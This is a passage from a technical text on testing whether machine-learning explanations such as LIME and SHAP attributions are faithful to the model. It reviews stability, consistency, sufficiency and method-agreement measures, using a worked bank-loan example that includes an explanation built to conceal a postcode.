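LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, and software for Shapley values usually samples feature combinations, so running either twice on the same input can give different numbers. If the user has capped the number of features in a LIME explanation, a small change in the fit can also replace one listed feature with another.

In the loan example, the exact Shapley values put the postcode first at 0.25, ahead of income and record at 0.20 each. Suppose the software instead averages over 10 random orders. In each order, the whole 0.40 shared by income and record goes to whichever comes later. If either comes later seven times or more, its estimate is at least 0.28 and it overtakes the postcode. One of the two overtakes the postcode in 34% of runs with 10 orders, and in about 1% with 100 orders.

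The replacement values are a second source of noise. SHAP software commonly replaces removed features with values from a background, a sample of cases from the training data, and averages the resulting outputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect on four public datasets. They explained each case five times with the same model, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time (a size common in SHAP's official tutorials), and compared the runs in pairs. With a neural network as the model, the top feature differed in 4.4% of pairs on a small German credit dataset and 5.9% on a diabetes dataset, but in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers' records. Two thirds of the borrowers they tested had at least two different top features across the five runs.

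The attribution values changed very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the ordinary distance between two attribution lists, it almost never exceeded the distance they would expect between random lists of a similar size. The order probably changes because several features often have nearly equal attributions, so a small shift can swap them. A refusal letter usually gives the main reasons without their attribution values, so the applicant sees the least stable part of the explanation.

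For one German applicant, the model predicted a 94% probability of bad credit risk. In one of five runs, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account and credit history. The attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 across the runs. If there is one right value, such as the value based on all the training data, at least one run missed it by 0.04 or more. By comparison, the applicant's highest-ranked feature had a median attribution of only 0.055. This applicant was an extreme case, and for the median applicant in the dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

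Larger backgrounds reduce the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. With all the training data as background, no pairs differed on the diabetes data, but 9% to 13% still differed for neural networks on the German data. This is probably because the software could try all 256 combinations of the eight diabetes features, but only 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations of the 16 German ones. A checker who pays per query can't easily afford such precision, because trying 1,024 combinations with 100 background cases each takes about 100,000 model outputs for a single explanation.

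LIME's explanations can also change from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, in which LIME consistently selected only three features while the rest of the list varied. *GLIME* (2023) measured agreement between image explanations by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME's default weighting scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies, the same score as two lists of seven features that share four. *GLIME* attributes this instability at least partly to the weighting, and its own variants were stable with 200 to 400 copies. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that sending the model fewer queries, the obvious way to reduce LIME's computation, makes repeated runs agree even less.

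Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores for this, both from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether repeated runs select the same features. If each run selects p features,

VSI = 100 · average over all pairs of runs of ( number of shared features / p )

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how well each feature's coefficients agree across runs. For each feature, the checker puts a 95% confidence interval around its coefficient in every run that selected it, then computes the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

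Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit model trained on Italian loan records, with 20 features, ten LIME runs per case and seven features per explanation. With well-chosen settings, the runs consistently gave a sensible explanation, in which the most important features were the applicant's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen weighting and penalty, every run gave a different explanation. The calculation took about ten seconds on a laptop, so it is practical to do routinely.

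When LIME selects seven features out of 20, a VSI of 35 is no better than chance, because two random selections share 35% of their features on average. CSI can be high just because the intervals are wide, and they are widest when LIME has used few copies and the coefficients are noisy. Settings that improve stability can also make the surrogate less local, so *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting at which the surrogate still fits the model well near the case.

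Agreement between runs is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. If a provider fixes the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, every repeat will return the same explanation with the same error. Hwang and colleagues got stable results in another way, by replacing the random background with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The unstable method was therefore much better for estimating the full-data values. Hwang and colleagues do not call the stable explanations wrong, because the summary changes the replacement values and therefore the question the explanation answers. Visani and colleagues also concede that a stable LIME explanation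 may still describe the model poorly.

Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence against an individual explanation, because two different explanations of the same score can't both be right if the model and the intended background stayed the same. If the provider retrained the model between runs, both explanations may be accurate, so the checker should at least confirm that the score hasn't changed. Noise between runs is no reason to suspect the provider of misleading anyone, and a larger sample may eliminate it.

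### Similar inputs

Two applicants who differ by a few euros of income would expect to get much the same explanation. The standard measure of this is the local Lipschitz constant, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied to explanations in 2018. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, and δ is a change to the input of size ε or less,

L(x) = max over all such δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The double bars stand for the size of a change, for example the square root of the sum of its squared parts. L is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input, so a small L means that all nearby inputs get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues use a variant called max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation, not divided by the change in the input.

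An outsider can try only some of the possible changes, so the largest ratio they find is a lower bound on L. A large ratio shows instability, but they may find a small one only because they missed the worst case. The ratio also depends on how they scale the inputs, since a change of one euro is not directly comparable to a change of one default. Sampling noise can ruin the measurement. If explanations of the same input typically differ by 0.05 between runs, changing the input by 0.01 will produce a ratio of around 5 even if the model's output and the exact explanation barely change. A checker should therefore measure the variation between runs first.

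In the loan example, taking away the applicant's stable income changes the Shapley values from (0.20, 0.20, 0, 0.25) to (0, 0, 0, 0.25). The input changes by 1 and the explanation by 0.28, so the ratio is 0.28. The attribution for her clean record correctly drops to zero, even though her record is the same, because under this model a clean record has no effect without a stable income. A bank that sent the concealing explanation, (0.325, 0.325, 0, 0), to every applicant would get a ratio of zero, the best possible score.

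The problem is worse for models whose output jumps abruptly. Suppose a model adds 0.40 to the score of anybody who earns at least €30,000. If the attribution is calculated by replacing income with zero, the correct attribution for income is 0 at €29,990 and 0.40 at €30,010. As the two incomes approach €30,000 from either side, the ratio grows without bound, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible result on the test. An explanation that gave both applicants the same attribution would be wrong by at least 0.20 for one of them.

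One response is to check whether explanations change when they should. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records how much the prediction and the explanation change. The explanation scores well if the regions that most affect it also most affect the prediction. The form letter from the bank would fail because it never changes, but so would some correct explanations. In a linear model, each feature has the same weight for every input, so a gradient explanation that correctly shows those weights stays the same however much the prediction changes.

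Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, object that the Lipschitz measure doesn't account for whether the prediction changed, though they didn't compute it. They rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images and kept only the pairs of original and altered images for which the model's top class stayed the same. They then compared each pair's heat maps by the similarity of their spatial structure, the correlation between their rankings, and the overlap of their 100 highest values. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the three measures averaged 0.72 for Grad-CAM and 0.33 for LIME. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which use gradients at the level of single pixels, scored 0.46 and 0.43.

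Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM does well because it produces a coarse grid, often only 7 by 7 cells, which smooths over small changes. If so, its lead comes from low resolution and is not evidence of fidelity, and they stress that stability in general is not such evidence either. The other methods' scores are also worse than they look, because the ranking correlation is scaled from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for unrelated rankings. LIME's 0.58 therefore means that the order of importance was barely preserved.

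The paper's filter is a good idea, but several of its results are doubtful. The paper reports that rotating and shifting images disturbs explanations more than noise or brightness does, with average scores of 0.50 and 0.56. But it compares the heat maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so even a perfect heat map that rotated with the image would lose points. The published shares of unchanged predictions are also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is 63%, but even the highest rates reported for the five kinds of change average only 41%.

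Even when two inputs get the same prediction, their explanations may correctly differ, because a model can reach the same output for different reasons. A checker with query access can investigate by repeating the removal tests on both inputs. If removing the same features, singly and in groups, lowers both scores by the same amounts, the model treats the two inputs alike and at least one of the explanations is probably wrong. If the drops differ in the same way as the explanations do, the instability comes from the model.

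### Cases that share an explanation

Dasgupta and colleagues approach fidelity through the cases that an explanation covers. They imagine a classifier that looks at a landscape photograph and names the type of habitat. It labels one picture "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that every other picture with the explanation "contains a zebra" also gets the label "savannah". Sufficiency requires the same of every picture that does contain a zebra, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Both are matters of degree:

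consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ]

Here f is the model's output, e is the explanation, and x′ is a case drawn at random from those that occur in practice. The score for a whole system is the average over all cases x. Sufficiency makes sense only if people can tell which cases an explanation applies to. Attributions often don't make this clear, so Dasgupta and colleagues test them only for consistency.

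Applicants can measure consistency without querying the model if they pool their letters. Suppose 100 applicants were told that their employment history was too short, and the bank refused 90 of them and approved the other 10 on worse terms. Each refused applicant got the same decision as 89 of the other 99, and each approved applicant got the same decision as 9 of the other 99. The average is 0.82, which is the chance of guessing an applicant's decision correctly by copying that of a random other applicant with the same letter. But if the bank refuses 90% of all applicants, sending everyone an identical letter would also score 0.82, so the checker has to compare the result with this base rate.

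The estimator of Dasgupta and colleagues does the same calculation for all explanations together. For n recorded cases,

M = (1/n) · Σ (number of other cases covered by e(xᵢ) with output f(xᵢ)) / (number of other cases covered by e(xᵢ))

For consistency, "covered" means that the other case received the same explanation, and for sufficiency it means that the explanation applies to it. A case whose explanation covers no other case counts as zero. This makes the estimate too low whenever the record contains explanations that occur only once. The expected squared error is at most

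4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )²

where the sum runs over all possible explanations π, p(π) is the share of cases that receive π, and q(π) is the share it covers. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from explanations too rare to check.

The number of cases needed therefore grows with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues give a rule that (12/ε) · log(3/ε) cases per possible explanation are enough for an expected squared error of ε. For 64 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), this comes to about 440,000 cases. That is far more than necessary, since by the formula above just over 500 cases give the same assurance, however common or rare each explanation is. In their experiments with decision trees that served as their own explanations, where the true score was 1, the estimate for a tree with 64 leaves was accurate with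 very few cases, but the estimate for a tree with 2,048 leaves took 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9.

An applicant who wants to check only her own letter needs a sample of people who received the same one. By a standard inequality, about 150 of them are enough to estimate the letter's consistency to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. But if one applicant in a thousand gets that letter, she would have to go through about 150,000 applications to find them.

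If no two cases share an explanation, consistency cannot be estimated reliably, however much data is collected. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two imaginary systems. One gives every case a different explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other sorts the cases into pairs with opposite outputs and gives both members of each pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. If the supply of cases is infinite, a finite sample will practically never include both members of a pair, so the two systems will look identical. The same problem arose in an experiment on film reviews, where one "explanation" highlighted every word. Its true consistency was 1, because identical reviews get identical labels, but the estimate was 0 because every review was different.

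Attributions with many decimals have this problem in practice. The checker can round them so that more cases match, but the result then depends heavily on the rounding, as the estimates of Dasgupta and colleagues for SHAP values show:

| Dataset | Full values | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
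| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Avila (manuscripts) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Exact SHAP values are perfectly consistent by construction. They add up to the output minus a constant, so two cases with the same list of values must have the same output. The low figures in the first column therefore don't mean that the explanations are inconsistent.

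This argument applies to every attribution that adds up to the output, whether or not the individual numbers are true. The concealing explanation in the loan example therefore passes. It can move the postcode's contribution to income and record, or even to the applicant's shoe size, and still be perfectly consistent as long as the total is right. Explanations in words can pass just as easily. If every refusal letter begins with "We have refused your application because", letters with the same wording will always go with the same decision, so the checker should remove the decision from the letters before comparing them.

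Failing the consistency test can be equally uninformative. If either a stable income or a clean record is enough to earn the 0.40, single-feature removal assigns zero to both features for an applicant who has both and for an applicant who has neither, although the second applicant's score is 0.40 lower. The zeros are the correct effects of each removal, but they don't determine the score. Gradients fail for a similar reason, since they measure how the output changes but not its starting level.

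Failing a consistency check does count against an explanation that is supposed to account for the decision by itself. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a model that checks whether two numbers have the same sign, and show LIME giving the same explanation for two inputs with opposite labels. LIME gave the second number an importance of 0.44 and the first number none, although the first number's sign was the only relevant difference between the inputs. Anyone who took that explanation as the reason for the label would be wrong about at least one of the inputs.

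Sufficiency is a better test of a rule, because a rule also applies to cases that the provider may have explained differently. Suppose the bank approves only applicants who score at least 0.60, which under the loan model requires a favoured postcode, but tells a successful applicant that she got the loan for her stable income and clean record. Applicants who fit this description but live elsewhere will have been refused, and each is a counterexample to the rule. If 90% of the applicants who fit the description have a favoured postcode, the rule's sufficiency is 0.90, and it misleads the other 10%. The checker should look at who the exceptions are before accepting a high average.

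Among applicants from a district where only half have a favoured postcode, the sufficiency of the same rule falls to 0.50. Dasgupta and colleagues found a milder effect when they split one income dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors was the most consistent in the first population (0.93) and SHAP in the second (0.89). A provider's score from one group of customers may therefore not hold for another. A provider can also raise sufficiency by narrowing its rules. When Dasgupta and colleagues raised Anchors' precision threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the rule for one person covered 1,690 people in the test data instead of 7,438, and its sufficiency rose from 0.95 to 0.98. A rule that covered only the applicant herself would have perfect sufficiency, because nobody else's decision could contradict it.

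## Comparing an explanation with independent attributions

Consistency and sufficiency tests compare one case with others. A checker can also test a single case by comparing the provider's attribution with a reference attribution that the checker computes or obtains separately. Software can do this for thousands of explanations and reduce each comparison to one number. That number is hard to interpret, though, because two correct attributions of the same output can differ a lot.

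The checker obtains the reference, usually by querying the model with one of the methods described earlier. The reference must explain the same output as the bank's explanation. If the bank explains the probability of refusal and the reference explains the probability of approval, every sign will be reversed. If the bank explains its decisions and the reference explains the score, the two may differ on the postcode and both be correct, because the postcode affects the score but not the decisions at an approval threshold of 0.45.

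The two attributions also have to use the same features. The bank may give one figure for "employment" where the reference has separate figures for job type and length of service. The checker can add the separate figures together, but the Shapley value of a group treated as one feature isn't always the sum of its members' values. After aligning the two attributions, the checker measures how well they agree and compares the result with the agreement expected by chance.

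### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always explain a prediction with several methods, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought attribution values from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear formula and SHAP divides up a total. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

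Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them use only the k features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, use any set of features the checker selects. If Tₐ and T_b are the top k features of two attributions, the simplest measure is

feature agreement = (number of features in both Tₐ and T_b) / k

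The table adds the average result for a random order with random signs, where d is the total number of features.

| Measure | Definition | Chance level | Top 5 of 7 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both attributions include | k/d | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 1/d | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | k/(2d) | 0.36 |
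| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position with the same sign | 1/(2d) | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 1/2 | 0.50 |

With seven features and k = 5, a feature agreement of 0.7 is no better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.3 is about twice the chance level. Rank agreement is also very strict. If one attribution moves a feature from outside the top five to first place and otherwise keeps the same order, the rest of the top five shifts down a place and the rank agreement is zero.

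### Two exact methods that disagree

In the loan example, suppose the checker uses single-feature removal as the reference. If tied features share the average of their positions, removal ranks (A, B, C, D) as (1.5, 1.5, 4, 3). The Shapley values rank them (2.5, 2.5, 4, 1), and the concealing explanation ranks them (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5). Spearman's measure is the ordinary correlation between two such lists. After subtracting the mean rank of 2.5 from each entry, the checker gets

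removal and Shapley: (0 + 0 + 2.25 − 0.75) / 4.5 = 0.33

removal and concealing: (1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5) / √(4.5 × 4) = 0.94

So the false explanation agrees with the reference almost perfectly, and the exact Shapley values agree with it poorly.

| Measure | Removal and Shapley | Removal and concealing | Shapley and concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 or 1.00 | 0.67 or 1.00 |
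| Rank correlation | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.83 or 1.00 | 0.50 or 0.67 |

(Where there are two values, the result depends on how the software handles the tie between employment and postcode in the concealing explanation.)

With only four features, chance could easily produce either correlation. Shuffling the concealing explanation's values among the features gives a correlation of 0.94 or more in one arrangement out of six. Shuffling the Shapley values gives 0.33 or more in five out of twelve.

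The two exact methods disagree only because of the term 0.40·A·B, which removal counts twice, once for each input, and Shapley values split between the inputs. Both methods give the postcode 0.25. For a joint effect of size c, removal therefore ranks income above the postcode when c is greater than 0.25, but Shapley values do so only when c is greater than 0.50. The bank's model has c = 0.40, so removal ranks income higher and Shapley values rank the postcode higher.

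If the model used 0.20·A + 0.20·B instead, the applicant would still score 0.75, and both methods would give (0.20, 0.20, 0, 0.25). The two attributions would have a rank correlation of 1, and the concealing explanation would score 0 against either. The comparison would therefore work well for a model without interactions, but an outsider usually can't assume that a black-box model lacks them.

### How much methods disagree in practice

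Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP that samples feature combinations, and four methods that use gradients. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, had labelled high or low risk. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The sampling-based methods used enough samples for their results to stabilize, so noise between runs can explain little of the disagreement.

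Agreement was lower still for a model that sorted news sentences by topic. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. The sentences averaged about 44 words, so chance would give about 0.02. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same predefined image regions, but two gradient methods applied to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the fineness of the image representation matters. It may, but the methods also differed, so we can't separate the two effects.

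They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of attributions for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The most common reasons were that one method was better in theory or more recent (33%), that one attribution fitted the participant's intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data (23%). A checker who chooses by intuition is judging plausibility and may discard the attribution that reveals a problem. The often-quoted result that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements in their own work comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two mentioned measuring fidelity.

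Differences in what the methods measure probably cause much of this disagreement. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ averages 2. For a case with X₂ = 2, a gradient gives X₂ an attribution of about 1, because the output rises by 1 for each unit. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference value to the input, gives about 2 if the reference value is 0 and about 0 if it is the average. All three numbers are correct.

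When Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, they too found that methods ranked the features differently for individual defendants. But when they compared attributions for one feature at a time across all defendants, most methods' attributions were highly correlated, except those of the plain gradient methods. If a feature has a linear effect, changing the reference value shifts all its attributions by the same amount and doesn't change the correlation.

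A checker with many cases can therefore compare each feature's attributions across applicants. A bank that concealed its use of the postcode would report an attribution of 0 for every applicant, while the checker would find 0.25 for some applicants and 0 for others.

### What makes a reference independent

Agreement between two attributions is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. LIME and sampled SHAP both rely on altered copies of the input, so if the model behaves strangely on those copies, both attributions can be wrong in the same way. Their correlation of 0.90 on image regions may therefore partly reflect their shared design. Koenen and Wright point out that in ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives exactly the same results as multiplying the gradient by the input. Agreement between those two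 methods therefore adds no evidence beyond what either one provides.

Using the same replacement value in both methods is enough to cause the same problem. For the refused applicant who scored 0.10, removal and Shapley values agreed perfectly when both used 0 as the replacement value, but neither explained anything.

A good reference attribution uses different altered inputs and replacement values from those used for the explanation, and comes from software that the provider doesn't control. It should also be computed from the model that made the decision. A checker without query access might instead train a substitute model on the bank's published decisions and compute attributions from it. If everyone with a favoured postcode in the recorded cases applied at the same branch, and nobody else applied there, a substitute could reproduce every decision by using the branch instead of the postcode.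 Its attribution for the postcode would then be zero, which is correct for the substitute but wrong for the bank's model.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) shows that even very similar models can have different attributions. Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts, varying only the random starting weights. The average distance between two networks' outputs was between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the same attribution method, applied to two networks on inputs they labelled the same way, gave very diverse attributions in most cases. The networks had to agree only on real inputs, but attribution methods also use gradients or outputs on altered inputs, and these can differ between networks. A substitute's high accuracy therefore does not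 guarantee that its attributions match those of the original.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the more general claim that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features closely track others (collinearity). The proof relies on there being equally good models that work differently. A checker using a substitute therefore has the least reason to trust the ranking of correlated features, such as branch and postcode.

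### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose in their July survey that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices. These are how they define a missing feature, what they use as the reference value, which path they follow from there to the input, and how they choose perturbations. Otherwise the disagreement may come from the choices. They recommend four steps:

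1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features.
2. Compare their definitions of a missing feature and their reference values.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave no other explanation.

The third step matters even for well-known software. Müller and colleagues found that Captum's default settings for LIME and SHAP used too few samples for many of the networks they tested, and that the number needed varied by network.

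The protocol doesn't quite fit the loan example. Removal and Shapley values explain the same score with the same features, both replace a missing feature with 0, and both are exact. They pass the first three steps, so their disagreement would count as substantive under the protocol, although neither attribution is wrong. The general principle fits this case better if each method's perturbations include the sets of features it removes. A checker should therefore also ask how each method combines its results.

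The requirements for shared choices and for an independent reference apply to different results, although they seem to conflict. Methods with little in common provide stronger evidence when they agree, and methods with nearly everything in common do so when they disagree.

The checker can repeat the provider's own method. If the bank says that its explanation consists of Shapley values with 0 as the replacement value, the checker can compute those exactly with 16 queries. The result is 0.20 for income and 0.25 for the postcode, which contradicts the bank's 0.325 and 0. The bank can't then explain the mismatch by saying that it used another method. If the bank won't name its method, the same comparison is much weaker evidence.

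### What a correct attribution leaves open

An applicant who receives an attribution usually wants to know what would happen if something about her changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that correct attributions from some of the most popular methods may be no help with this. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output for the baseline, which may be a single replacement value or a sample of cases. When a model is a sum of one-feature models, a linear method gives each feature the same attribution it would get if that feature's model stood alone.

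Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for example that its score falls or rises as income changes slightly around the applicant's present income. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, whatever rule the person uses,

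specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously near its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption.

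For example, two lenders might score applicants on income alone. Both give 0.30 to an applicant with no income and 0.60 to one who earns €40,000, but above €40,000 the first lender's score rises and the second's falls. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires income to have an attribution of 0.30 under both models for the applicant who earns €40,000. She therefore can't tell from her attribution whether a raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution value and any local behaviour, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both.

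One study of cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that values near zero don't justify that conclusion. It also means that reproducing a bank's SHAP values exactly confirms the calculation, but not a customer's belief that more income would raise her score.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets, changing single features by up to 10% of their range. They used attributions to predict whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which direction of change would raise the output. In almost all experiments, predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better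 on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the output of a single attribution method. It doesn't prove that attribution methods must disagree, which is how Sarpong and Commey interpret it. It also doesn't cover the loan example, whose features have only two values. A gradient still reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods still recover the right behaviour for a linear model. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and querying the model directly.

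Suppose the question is whether changes of up to δ in one feature ever move the output by at least ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. With n random queries, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of over 90%. For ten features that may change together, reaching the same probability takes about 20,000 queries. The checker also has to assume a value for L, and no value is valid for a model with a sharp cut-off, such as one that adds 0.40 at an income of €30,000.

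### Choosing explanations for closer testing

Given these results, low agreement with a reference is a poor reason to call an explanation false. Comparison is more useful for choosing which explanations to test further. A checker with 10,000 explanations can't investigate each one, but can compute references automatically and start with the explanations that agree with them least. Most of these will probably be honest, since methods often give different results even when used honestly, but checking each false alarm takes only a few more queries.

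The loan example suggests using at least two references. A checker who used only removal would investigate the Shapley explanation, which has a correlation of 0.33, and pass the concealing one, which has a correlation of 0.94. If the checker also computes Shapley values and sorts the explanations in ascending order by the lower of their two correlations, the concealing explanation comes first, with a correlation of 0.

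The individual attributions are more informative than any of these summaries. The postcode has an attribution of 0.25 in both references and zero in the explanation, so it is the obvious feature to test. A checker who computed the removal attribution has already run that test, but the rank correlation of 0.94 does not show the result.

### Predicting the output from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) reject both comparison with a reference and perturbation tests in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Benchmarks for linear models often use the model's coefficients as the true attribution for every input. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, the six agreement measures give the same result for every explanation that has two positive numbers with the larger one first, and that result would be the same if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01. This is a fair criticism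 of measures based on ranks and signs, but a checker can avoid part of the problem by computing a new reference for each input and comparing the values. Rawal and colleagues also argue that each perturbation test favours the explanation method that uses the same kind of perturbation.

Their alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output in real cases. For each case, the checker uses only the n features with the largest attributions to find the k most similar cases in the data. The checker then predicts the model's output for the original case from its outputs for these neighbours. An explanation method's AXE score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

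For example, a model approves any applicant whose first feature is positive, and one applicant's two features both equal 2. Nearly all her nearest neighbours by the first feature were approved, so an explanation that ranks this feature highest scores close to 1. About half her nearest neighbours by the second feature were refused, so an explanation that ranks that feature highest scores about 0.5. A perturbation test would not distinguish the two explanations unless it lowered the first feature to zero or below.

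AXE requires no new queries, so it suits a checker who has only a record of inputs, decisions and attributions. It also avoids off-distribution inputs, which helped in an experiment by Rawal and colleagues. The models in the experiment decided almost entirely on a protected feature such as race or sex, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP would identify a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues compared the scores of explanations that named the protected feature as most important with the scores of those that named a harmless one. AXE gave the true explanations higher scores in all ten settings, at least 0.955 against at most 0.765 for the false ones. A test that perturbed the top feature failed in three settings, and one that perturbed the least important features failed in seven.

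The experiment favoured AXE because each model relied on a single feature and only the top feature of each explanation counted. Suppose instead that the bank approves scores of at least 0.60, so applicants need a stable income, a clean record and a favoured postcode. For a successful applicant, the top two features of the concealing explanation are income and record. If 90% of people with a stable income and a clean record also have a favoured postcode, about 90% of her neighbours on those features got the loan. The top two features by Shapley value are postcode and, say, income. If 70% of people with a favoured postcode and a stable income also have a clean record, only about 70% of her neighbours on those features got the loan, so the false explanation predicts the decision better than the true one.

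AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If everyone with a favoured postcode applied at one branch and nobody else did, an explanation that cited the branch would score exactly as well as one that cited the postcode. No method limited to those cases could distinguish the two, but a checker with query access could by changing only the postcode, even if nobody had ever submitted an application with that combination of branch and postcode.

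Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tabular data and models with two possible outputs. AXE ignores signs, so it would give the same score to an explanation in which a stable income counted against the applicant and one in which it counted in their favour. The score also has to be compared with a base rate, because if the bank refuses 90% of applicants, even useless features will predict about 90% of decisions correctly when k is large. The score for a single explanation can rest on very little evidence. In one diabetes prediction, SHAP scored 1.0 and LIME 0.6, but with k = 5 this means only that two more neighbours matched the model's output for SHAP.

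## Testing the checks on models whose workings are known

Any of these checks can raise a false alarm, by marking down an explanation that matches the model, or miss, by passing one that doesn't. Counting these errors requires knowing the right explanation, which someone checking a black-box model doesn't have. In the loan example, we know the formula. Four of the six perturbation scores ranked both honest attributions above the concealing one, but the two based on single-feature changes ranked the concealing one above the Shapley values.

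One invented applicant isn't enough to estimate an error rate. For larger tests, researchers use a model simple enough to read, generate data from a rule they wrote, or train a model to depend on a feature they planted.

### Models simple enough to read

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes/no questions about single features, so anyone can see which features led to it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained such trees on synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image contains circles, squares and crosses, and the tree predicts a value calculated from the number of each shape. The explanation of a prediction consists of the pixels the tree used, weighted by how well each question separated the training data. Because this explanation comes from the tree itself, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues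 expected every fidelity measure to give it a perfect score. They used 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing, first with black backgrounds and then, with a new tree, with textured ones.

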